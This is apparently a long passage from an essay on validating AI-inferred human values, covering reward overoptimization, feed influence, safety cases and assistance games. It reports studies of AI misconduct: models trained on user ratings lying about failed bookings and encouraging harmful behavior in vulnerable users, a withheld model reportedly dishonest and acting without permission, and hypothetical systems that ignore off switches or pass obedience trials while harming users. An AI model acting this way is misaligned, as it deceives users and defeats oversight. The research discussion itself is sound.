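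A limit on divergence also depends on how the developer measures it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions with a proxy reward. Early in training, as the proxy reward rose, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A divergence that small between whole answers could have changed accuracy by at most about eight percentage points. Unless chance played a large part, the logged figure must have understated how much the answers had changed. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers were also longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

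A more selective defense is to train several reward models and trust only the scores on which they agree. If one model gives the oysters 1 and another gives them 0.2, an assistant that uses the lowest score will order something else. McKinney and colleagues tried a milder version, averaging five models, in a small environment where an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Single models sometimes mistakenly gave high rewards in the other room, which the original agent had rarely visited, and new agents trained on a single model often did badly. Every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the original.

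In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used language models to test both averaging the reward models' scores and taking the lowest. With small reward models, averaging did no better than using the latest model alone. Both methods improved substantially when the reward models were larger. Using several models takes more computing power, and taking the lowest score also makes a system avoid good but unfamiliar options, so an excellent new restaurant would look as doubtful as the oysters. Using several models also doesn't help when they all share a mistake, such as leaving out the company of the woman's colleagues.

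Gathering new feedback addresses the oyster problem most directly, because it asks people about the options that optimization has started to favor. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing a policy against it, again with a large reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, hard optimization pushed the gold score below zero. In later rounds the gold score stayed positive, and the gap between it and the learned score shrank. But improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The safest approach was to keep all the old comparisons and restart from the original language model each round, although this discards what the previous policy had learned. Policies that started from a badly overoptimized one often failed to recover.

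More feedback also brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues find that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent. The formula fits their experiments well, but the logarithm without the square root fits almost as well. Their labels also came from a reward model, and they used the gold score to find each peak.

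New feedback also comes only after the system has tried something. The woman can rate the oysters 0 after one bad lunch, and the assistant can stop ordering them. If it also managed her savings, it could lose the money before she had a chance to object. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep improving the outcome by repeatedly updating the reward, but only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person must also choose the attributes that currently matter most and remain able to change the reward or switch the system off. If the system can waste resources, the best worst-case strategy in their model is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

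## What does behavior prove once an AI system has shaped it?

New feedback can correct an inferred reward only if the system hasn't already shaped that feedback. Suppose a news app offers each story as a video and as an article, and people left to themselves open the video half the time. The company fits a model that wrongly predicts 80 percent and uses it to build a feed that promotes videos. A few months later, users open the video 80 percent of the time. When the company tests the model on that month's choices, none of which it used for fitting, the prediction is exactly right. Yet randomly chosen users who never got the feed still open the video half the time.

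This is circular validation, or testing a model of people's values on behavior that the model, or a system built on it, helped to produce. Suppose the company scores the model by its average loss, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery game. The model's loss would have been 0.92 on the original behavior, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option a 50% chance. On the new behavior, the unchanged model's loss is 0.50. An analyst who assumes softmax choice with β at 1 would now conclude that a video is worth 1.39 more than an article, even though users without the feed choose as if the two were worth the same.

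The Google Maps test may have had this problem too. Holding out test data doesn't help if the system has influenced all the data.

### How a feed can move a choice

The feed could have reached 80 percent by changing users' options, beliefs, habits or values. Which of these it changed affects how much users' later behavior can still show about what they value.

If the feed shows four videos for every article, someone who taps at random will open a video 80 percent of the time. The raw share of videos she opens is therefore poor evidence of what she values, but an analyst who knows what was on her screen can correct for it. A softmax model that assigns equal value to all five items also predicts 80 percent, so the analyst would infer no difference in value between a video and an article.

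When users' beliefs change, their choices can become worse or better evidence of what they value. If the feed mostly pairs new videos with old articles, users may wrongly conclude that the app's articles are always out of date. Their later choices would then mislead an analyst, as the driver's trips do when she imagines roadworks. But a user who assumed videos were shallow might watch a few and find they explain things well. Her later choices would then show more about what she values than her earlier ones did.

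Habits generally make behavior weaker evidence of what people value. After months of tapping the top video, a user may keep tapping it on days when she would rather read. The company could test for this as the experiments on rats did, by checking whether she still opens the video when it is less useful to her, such as on a train where she can't play sound.

A user may also come to care about something new, such as seeing the places she used to read about. Her later choices are then good evidence of what she values now, but they don't show that the model was right about her when it first predicted 80 percent. Such a change doesn't necessarily corrupt her values. A teacher who gets a student to love opera has changed what the student values, and the student may be grateful. People have better grounds for complaint if someone changed their values by deceiving them or hiding the alternatives,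 or if they would reject the change on learning how it happened.

A harder case is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simple metric takes the place of a richer value. A woman who wants to be healthy might buy a step counter and end up wanting steps instead. A reward for steps would then predict her behavior better than a reward for health. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases, but points out that metrics also help people make decisions when the real value is too hard to measure.

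One of Neth's examples shows why the harm is hard to judge. Someone who values happiness and beauty equally, and has limited resources for both, starts to pursue happiness alone. She ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If she began with 3 units of each, her total has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if she began with 2 of each, it has risen from 4. Her later behavior is the same in both cases, so an analyst who sees only that behavior can't tell whether the metric made her better or worse off by her original values.

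### Models that make themselves accurate

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Let D(θ) be the data that result when someone acts on a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards for such a model:

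- A model θ\* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ\*), the data that θ\* itself brings about.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model θ is scored on its own data, D(θ).

Retraining a stable model on the behavior it causes produces the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using the data it induces.

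Stable and optimal models can differ from each other and from the model that best describes people before anyone acts on it. Suppose certain users open videos 60 percent of the time when the model predicts 50 percent, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the actual share by 0.3 points. If a video counts as 1 and an article as 0, Perdomo and colleagues' formulas for a biased coin give these results.

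| Prediction | What users then do | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, their share without any push | 63% | 0.234 |
| 64.3%, the stable model | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| 75%, the performatively optimal model | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model overestimates the share of videos by 7.5 points and still has the lowest error. Pushing users toward videos makes them more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the overestimate raises it. The model that best describes what these users would do without a push has the highest error of the three.

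The effect can be much stronger. Suppose users tap at random and the feed sets the share of videos equal to the model's prediction. A prediction of 20, 50 or 80 percent will then come true exactly, so every model is stable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) calls stability a "vacuous guarantee of performance" in self-fulfilling settings like this. The average squared error is 0.25 for a prediction of 50 percent, 0.16 for 80 percent, and zero for 100 percent, so a company that judged models by this error would choose a feed with no articles.

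More encouragingly, Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining will settle on a stable model close to the optimal one if small changes to the model change people's behavior only slightly and the loss function has a suitable shape. This helps a bank that wants accurate forecasts, but stability and optimality here concern prediction. They don't measure whether the result matches what people wanted beforehand or would endorse on reflection.

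### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on X provides some of the best evidence that a feed can change what people later do and say. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

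The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
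| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. The shifts in attitude are small. If the combined attitudes followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person who had switched to the algorithm would be more conservative than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 53 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on combined attitudes runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

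Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. People who had the algorithm turned off mostly kept the accounts they already followed, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts. The researchers also checked what people would have seen in their chronological feeds. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed off it. A company that used the chronological feed as a neutral baseline would partly be measuring its algorithm's earlier influence.

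The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups differed from the start, since users had chosen their original setting. The researchers found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. Turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same users would have tested persistence more directly, but the researchers did not do this.

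The study found no significant effect on well-being, and it doesn't show that people's basic values changed. Someone who thinks worse of Ukraine's president because she has read new claims about him has changed her beliefs. Following more activists changes her options. A new ranking of policy priorities comes closer to a change of values, but it could follow from new beliefs about crime or inflation. The sample was too small to compare groups of users reliably, though the shifts seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The results cover only one platform in one year.

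### Whose judgment counts?

If an AI system can change what a person wants, a developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes by letting the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change that state.

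In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially gives each showing a reward of −100, but after the content has influenced him, he gives each showing +100. If the system shows it to him three times, the total is −300 by his original rewards and +300 by his later ones.

| Whose reward counts | Total for three showings |
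|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on long-run engagement resembles the second row, because each click comes from the user as she is at the time. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles the third row, because people rate an answer after reading it. Both kinds of training reward a system for changing Bob.

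Letting the earlier Bob decide avoids that problem here but fails in other cases. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the company inferred his reward, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Retraining might not help, because Bob would again say he wanted conspiracy content. The earlier self can also be wrong about how it will feel to get what it wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

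Judging the system by the preferences of the uninfluenced Bob in the last row is more attractive, since people change without AI systems too. But under this standard, the system gets no credit for helping someone improve in ways she wouldn't have managed alone, which is what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues also consider having the system act only when every version of the person would prefer its policy to having no system, which in Bob's case means it does nothing.

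The mathematics doesn't determine which version of Bob to trust. Suppose the same numbers describe a student who dislikes opera until a tutor plays him some, and then loves it. Most people would side with the later self in this case, although the rewards and possible actions are the same as Bob's. The developer needs a normative assumption about which changes are legitimate, just as with the choice of planner.

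An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes a way to use the uninfluenced self in practice. A company would train a model of how users' preferences change, then use it to forecast the preferences users would develop under a new recommender and under one that picks items at random. It would penalize the new recommender by the difference between how much users would value its chosen items with the first set of preferences and how much they would value the same items with the second. In simulations, this penalty let a recommender avoid manipulating users while still keeping them engaged.

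No real users took part. The method also assumes that the company knows how preferences produce choices, so a wrong planner could distort every forecast. A random feed would still occasionally show Bob conspiracy content, so it isn't the same as no feed.

### Feedback from people the system has influenced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, one model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the failure and gave better ratings when they believed the claim. Those ratings were evidence that users falsely believed they had a booking, rather than evidence of good service.

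In another setting, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few preferred answers that encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the behavior, while advising everyone else properly. The trained model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm, since 98 percent of them received appropriate answers.

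Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulated users were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the users' behavior was unrealistic. The experiments show what training can produce if some people rate in these ways, but not how many people do.

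Experiments with people show a milder version of the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm their actions or didn't. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covers two of the three experiments, reports that people rated the affirming answers about 9 percent higher in quality.

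Training a chatbot on such ratings, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o update, would make it affirm users more. The ratings may also be partly circular, because someone whom a chatbot has just persuaded that she was right has a reason to think its answer was accurate. The higher ratings could also come from the pleasure of being agreed with, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

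In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. That judgment provided an outside standard, though it was only a crowd's opinion. The live conversations had no such standard, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not what they later did.

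### Keeping some behavior out of the loop

The company with the video feed can expose its mistake by keeping a random group of users off the feed. Comparing this holdout group with the other users shows that the feed changed behavior by 30 percentage points, but not whether the change came through options, beliefs, habits or values. The company should therefore also give both groups the same choices and relevant facts. If the difference disappears when everyone sees one video and one article side by side, the feed had mainly changed people's options.

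The X experiment suggests that taking the algorithmic feed away from existing users can make an influential algorithm look harmless, because they still follow the accounts it led them to. A company should therefore form its holdout group before people first use the system.

Holdout groups become less informative as a system spreads, because people influence one another. Suppose using the feed raises a person's share of videos by 10 points, and living among people who all use it raises the share by another 20. In a small trial, users reach 60 percent and everyone else stays near 50. Once nearly everyone has the feed, users reach 80 percent and the holdout group reaches 70. The measured difference is 10 points both times, although the feed has now raised its users' share by 30. The company could reduce this problem by holding out whole towns or schools, but people there would still read news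 publishers had designed for the feed. People held out from one AI assistant may also use another instead.

Records from before people used the system avoid this problem, if other AI systems hadn't already influenced those people. With such a record, the company would have known that its users once opened videos only half the time. But people change for ordinary reasons after the record is made, and it contains no choices among things that didn't exist yet. If the company treats every change since then as damage, it will make the same mistake as a system that always serves the earlier Bob. People who grow up with AI systems will have no such record, except perhaps from early childhood.

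Medical researchers sometimes use a washout period, in which patients stop a treatment so that its effects can fade before the next measurement. The company could likewise turn off the feed for a month and test users again. This would help with short-lived effects, such as a mood or a crowded screen. Habits take longer to fade. Allcott and colleagues paid phone users to cut back, and those users were still using their apps less several weeks after the payments ended. On X, seven weeks without the algorithm changed little. If behavior stays the same after a washout, the system may have had no influence or a lasting one, and we can't tell which from the washout alone. A washout also requires a setting free of the influence, which will be hard to find if the user's search engine, phone and workplace all rely on similar models.

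The company could also test its model on people who have never used any such system. Their behavior can show whether the model predicts choices that no feed has shaped, but they may differ from users in other ways. Even among X users, those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often had a college education, and used the site more for news. Researchers can adjust for traits they have recorded, but not for whatever else leads someone to avoid a feed. As AI use becomes nearly universal, the people still unexposed will increasingly be those who refuse it or can't get it, and their choices will be a poorer guide to what everyone else would have wanted.

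## Which combination of evidence could justify relying on inferred values?

How much evidence an inferred reward needs depends on what someone plans to do with it. A shop that only wants to forecast next month's orders can ignore most of the problems described so far. Whether a customer buys from habit or because the shop's recommendations taught her to hardly affects the forecast, as long as she buys again. But her reasons matter a great deal if an AI system will be spending her money for her.

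### Arguments for a stated use

Educational testers have a method for deciding what evidence each use of a test needs. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of a test's scores, never the test itself. More ambitious claims tend to be more useful, but they need more support. Even good evidence about what a score means doesn't justify every decision based on it. For example, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a checklist for assessing how well trainees set up a surgical robot. Experts chose the checklist's items, and independent raters agreed in their scores. This evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

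Researchers who follow Kane write out every claim that leads from raw observations to the decision, then look for evidence for each one. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, link the claims so that each becomes the starting point for the next. They warn that researchers who skip this step may report whatever evidence is easy to collect. Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, apply five kinds of claim to an attribute that nobody can observe directly. If any one of them lacks supporting evidence, the whole argument is in doubt.

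Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant read a year of her calendar and card payments. She accepted 45 of 50 invitations to evening work calls, so an analyst who assumes softmax choice with β at 1 infers that a call is worth ln 9, or about 2.20, more to her than a free evening. Before the assistant accepts calls on her behalf, the analyst would have to support five claims:

- Scoring: the records show her own choices, and not calls that her calendar accepted automatically.
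- Generalization: another year of invitations would give about the same reward.
- Extrapolation: the reward also describes how she chooses outside these records, such as when a colleague asks her in person.
- Interpretation: she accepts calls because she values the work, and not because she finds it hard to refuse.
- Implications: she will be better off if the assistant accepts calls for her.

Accurate prediction on held-out data supports the claim about generalization, and accurate prediction in changed conditions supports the claim about extrapolation. Neither shows why she accepts the calls or whether the assistant's help would benefit her. Raymond and colleagues note that language testers treat the benefit to the people affected as a separate claim, which researchers can check only once a test is in use.

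Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a use of it is justified. The two can be separated here, since an assistant that spots duplicate charges could save the woman money without anyone knowing much about her values. That is a good reason to report the two kinds of evidence separately, which an analyst can do while still writing out the whole chain.

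### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries used a similar kind of argument, called a safety case, before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Like Kane's arguments, a safety case supports a particular use, but its conclusion is about harm. A safety case for the calendar assistant could rely on a spending limit of $50 a week and the woman's ability to undo bookings, without showing that the assistant knows what she values. Even a perfectly accurate reward wouldn't make the assistant safe by itself, because a thief could still take it over and empty her account.

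The UK's AI Security Institute published templates for safety cases in 2024, and three of four leading developers had committed to using them, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Cases*, a machine-written summary last updated in January 2026. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before wider release. During research, the company relies heavily on containment because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment.

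OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. According to reporting quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter commentary, the model wasn't always honest about its actions and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. The commentary describes OpenAI's proposed safety case for training new models as much better than current practice but unlikely to be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a later proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level. The proposal doesn't specify how to enforce this.

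These efforts mostly concern whether people can contain, monitor and trust a model. They would limit the harm an assistant could do with a wrong reward, but they wouldn't show that its reward was right.

### Threats and evidence

To show that the inferred reward is right, an analyst has to address several threats, each with a different kind of evidence.

| Threat | Evidence that bears on it | What remains |
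|---|---|---|
| Wrong planner | Her choices in tasks where her goal is known | She may make different errors in other tasks |
| Habit | Whether she stops when the action no longer gets her what she wanted | She may have come to enjoy the action itself |
| Misunderstanding | Her choices after she learns the facts | False beliefs that nobody has noticed |
| Shared measurement error | Several values, each measured by very different methods | Errors that affect all the methods |
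| Untested interventions | Randomized trials of each class of action | New classes of action, and doubts about the outcome measured |
| Poor coverage | Her feedback on options that optimization favors | Options too rare or too dangerous to try |
| AI influence | Comparison with people who never used the system, and records from before she did | Influence that reaches everyone, and ordinary changes over time |

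Evidence about one threat can't make up for a lack of evidence about another. Suppose each of the seven threats still has a 5 percent chance of being present after testing, and the threats are independent. The chance that none is present is then 0.95⁷, or about 70 percent. It would be higher if the threats tended to occur together.

No row in the table supplies a normative assumption, such as whether the woman's mistake is accepting a call in the afternoon or regretting it in the evening.

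### One assistant, four uses

If the assistant only forecasts how many evening calls the woman will accept, the analyst can rely mainly on how well the model predicts held-out choices. Suppose the model gives each of fifty new invitations a 90 percent chance of acceptance, and she accepts about 45. The forecast is good whether she values the work, acts from habit or wrongly thinks her manager insists on these calls. The analyst would also need to consider coverage if she changed jobs, and AI influence if colleagues saw the forecast and began inviting her to every call because she was likely to accept.

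A more useful assistant might draft replies to invitations and prepare to cancel subscriptions, such as a $40-a-month gym membership she last used in March. It sends nothing until she approves it. The analyst still doesn't need to know exactly how much she values a free evening, because she makes each decision herself. But the analyst needs evidence that the drafts are usually right, that she notices when they aren't, and that mistakes are easy to undo. Reversible controls on the assistant don't guarantee that its actions can be undone, since she can rejoin a gym but can't attend a dinner that took place last night. The analyst shouldn't treat her approvals as proof of what she values, because she may approve a reply just because the assistant has already written it.

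Suppose the assistant plans her week without asking her, within a fixed budget and using only kinds of arrangements that she has often made before. Every row of the table matters here, because the assistant will choose the week with the highest inferred reward, even if that week ranks highest only because of an error. If each kind of arrangement makes up at least 5 percent of the records and the average error in the reward is 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound from the lunch example limits her regret on any one choice to 0.002/0.05 = 0.04.

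The analyst can't estimate that average error by predicting more of her acceptances. Her informed judgment of each arrangement a month later would be a better reference. The analyst could also randomly choose which weeks the assistant plans and which she plans herself. Twenty-six weeks of each would be a small sample, and habits she formed in the assistant's weeks might carry over into her own. A trial with thousands of users would give a more precise estimate, but mainly for the average user. Good results from both would be a reasonable basis for letting the assistant plan ordinary weeks. They wouldn't justify letting it invest her savings, because a new class of action needs its own trials.

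In the most extreme case, a highly capable system might take over her calendar and accounts and pursue whatever she values over the coming decades by any legal means that works. It might decide that she should change careers, move abroad or stop seeing certain friends. For this use, the third column of the table matters most. She has never faced most of the options the system might choose, so the records don't cover them. Nobody can run the next thirty years of her life twice to compare two policies, and the system will have influenced her by the time she judges the results. No combination of the evidence in the table would justify this use.

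### Keeping the assistant unsure

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed an approach that makes certifying a reward in advance less important. In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains, the system treats the person's behavior as evidence about her goal and stays uncertain about what that goal is. If it also treats her decision to switch it off as evidence, it can have a reason not to interfere with its off switch.

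Suppose the calendar assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an evening call is worth 4 points to the woman and a 40 percent chance that it costs her 4. Accepting the call without asking is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points on average. If the assistant asks first and she always decides correctly, the average is 2.4, because she refuses the bad calls. If she decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

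2.4 − 4e,

which is better than acting alone as long as e is below 0.4. In this example, then, the assistant should ask whenever it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Once it is 95 percent sure that the call is good for her, it will ask only if it puts her error rate below 5 percent.

The approach is no longer limited to very small problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that played an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

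Deferring also has a drawback. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of her does better by acting on the preferences it infers than by always obeying, though it must sometimes disobey her to gain this advantage. In their simulations, robots whose reward functions contained irrelevant features still did well and obeyed more often. Robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the calendar assistant can't represent the value of seeing friends, that omission may therefore make it more likely to overrule its user.

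Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often a reward fitted to a single order would lead it to choose what the person ordered. A robot with the right features should almost always make that choice, so a low rate suggests that a feature is missing, and the robot continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, the test helped simulated robots that lacked features and did not harm the others.

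### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty protects the woman only if the assistant is uncertain about what it has got wrong. Carey (2017) illustrates this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. A correctly programmed system can tell from the person's orders which value applies. But in 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A system with this error always takes the risky action, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than the 1 it would get from the safe action.

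This causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases. Even if the person gives perfect orders, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or about −1. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system estimates that ignoring it will yield 54. If programmers force the system to stop on command, the person can get an average of 0.9, but the system may then try to avoid the situation in which she can give that command.

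Carey also describes how a system could pass the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose a person always takes the better of two actions, but the system records both as the same action and always performs the worse one when it acts. It predicts her choices perfectly during the trial, then harms her indefinitely. The calendar assistant would make this mistake if it recorded "decline" and "decline but suggest another day" as the same reply and always sent a flat refusal. It would correctly predict every invitation the woman declined, but she would gradually lose her friends.

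A system can be impossible to correct even without a programming error. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. To build the shape she wants, she must put the next block at the side. The other shape allows a block at the side or on top, so standard IRL treats a side block as only twice as likely if she wants her shape as if she wants the other. If the robot starts with a 25 percent belief in her shape, a side block raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, or 40 percent, and the robot goes on to complete the wrong shape. A block on top wouldn't help her either, because only the other shape allows it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't raise the robot's belief above 40 percent.

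Their solution is a robot that assumes she chooses moves partly to inform it, so it can treat a block at the side as a signal. They prove that this works in a limited class of games and test it on the blocks. Other researchers worry that such a robot could be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether people act to communicate.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a system must model its uncertainty about her preferences to remain under her supervision. Carey's examples are compatible with this, since they show only that uncertainty isn't enough. They are a bigger problem for proposals such as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which treats uncertainty as a warning that the learned reward may be wrong, because the system with the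 sign error shows no such uncertainty.

Comparing different sources of evidence can catch such errors. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some methods that allow this comparison can usually recover the true reward even when part of the evidence is corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't allow it, and they call assistance games a borderline case. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. Engineers could certify the module without first proving that the system had learned what people value. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

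### Asking for less

Christiano's *ambitious vs narrow value learning* distinguishes two aims for a system that learns what a person wants. An ambitious system would learn her preferences about the distant future completely enough to keep pursuing them after her death. A narrow one would learn, for example, that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. It might correct what she would recognize as errors, but it wouldn't replace her plans with very different ones to serve her deeper values.

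Narrow goals are much easier to validate, because by Tuesday evening the woman knows whether she got her appointment and whether anyone complained. But Christiano acknowledges that people will eventually want machines to make much better long-term plans than they can, which seems to require the ambitious aim. He suggests that narrow learning could still help a great deal. A system could learn goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as keeping people in control of their AI systems. It could also help people avoid errors while they deliberate, and a person's values might then be whatever she would endorse after enough deliberation.

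This postpones some of the hardest questions, but a goal such as keeping people in control is harder to check than a Tuesday appointment. The calendar assistant might leave the woman able to cancel anything while making her so dependent on its plans that she never does. An analyst would need a definition of control that covers such cases. People who deliberate can also reach different conclusions depending on where they start. Christiano himself says researchers don't yet understand very well how narrow learning relates to controlling superintelligent systems.

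Explicit rules leave less to infer. The woman could forbid the assistant to sign contracts, spend more than $50 a week or delete messages. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a separate reward for keeping the off switch working. It also proves that a system can be correctable without being beneficial, and vice versa. For example, an assistant that stops whenever the woman tells it to may still plan terrible weeks for her. Rules and norms agreed for the assistant's role can therefore limit how it acts on a doubtful reward, but it still needs some way to choose among the actions they allow.

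*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption. In an assistance game, the system is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but the game assumes that she has one. If her values don't combine into a single number, there is no such function to infer. The paper also argues that a reward inferred in one environment may not apply after the AI system changes that environment. Both arguments are strongest against relying on inferred values for open-ended guidance. The woman may have no exchange rate between friendship and her career, but she can still know that she doesn't want two meetings at the same time.

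### What correction assumes

People may not need to validate an inferred reward if they can correct the system whenever it goes wrong. For that to work, the woman has to notice what the assistant did, recognize it as a mistake, and be willing and able to correct it before it does much harm. The assistant also has to understand her correction.

It is easy to overestimate how many of an assistant's mistakes its user notices. Suppose the assistant makes 200 decisions a month and 10 of them are wrong. If she checks every decision and catches 80 percent of the mistakes, two get through. If she starts to skim after half a year of things going well, she may catch only 30 percent, so seven get through. Her corrections would fall from eight a month to three, and an analyst who counted corrections would think the assistant had improved.

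An analyst could estimate how many of an assistant's mistakes a user misses by planting harmless ones, with her consent. If she catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, she probably catches about 60 percent of similar real ones. But some real mistakes are harder to see. She will notice a meeting scheduled for three in the morning, but she won't notice that the assistant has declined an old friend's invitation unless it tells her. Correction therefore depends on honest reports from the assistant, which OpenAI could not count on with GPT-6.1 Astra.

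The woman's corrections can also repeat her errors. If she wrongly believes that her manager expects her on evening calls, she will overrule an assistant that declines them. If she finds it hard to refuse an invitation when it arrives, she may override a plan she made calmly the day before. Her corrections are more behavior, so the analyst still has to decide which of them reflect what she values. She would need the facts and some time to think before her corrections could reveal more than her original choices did.

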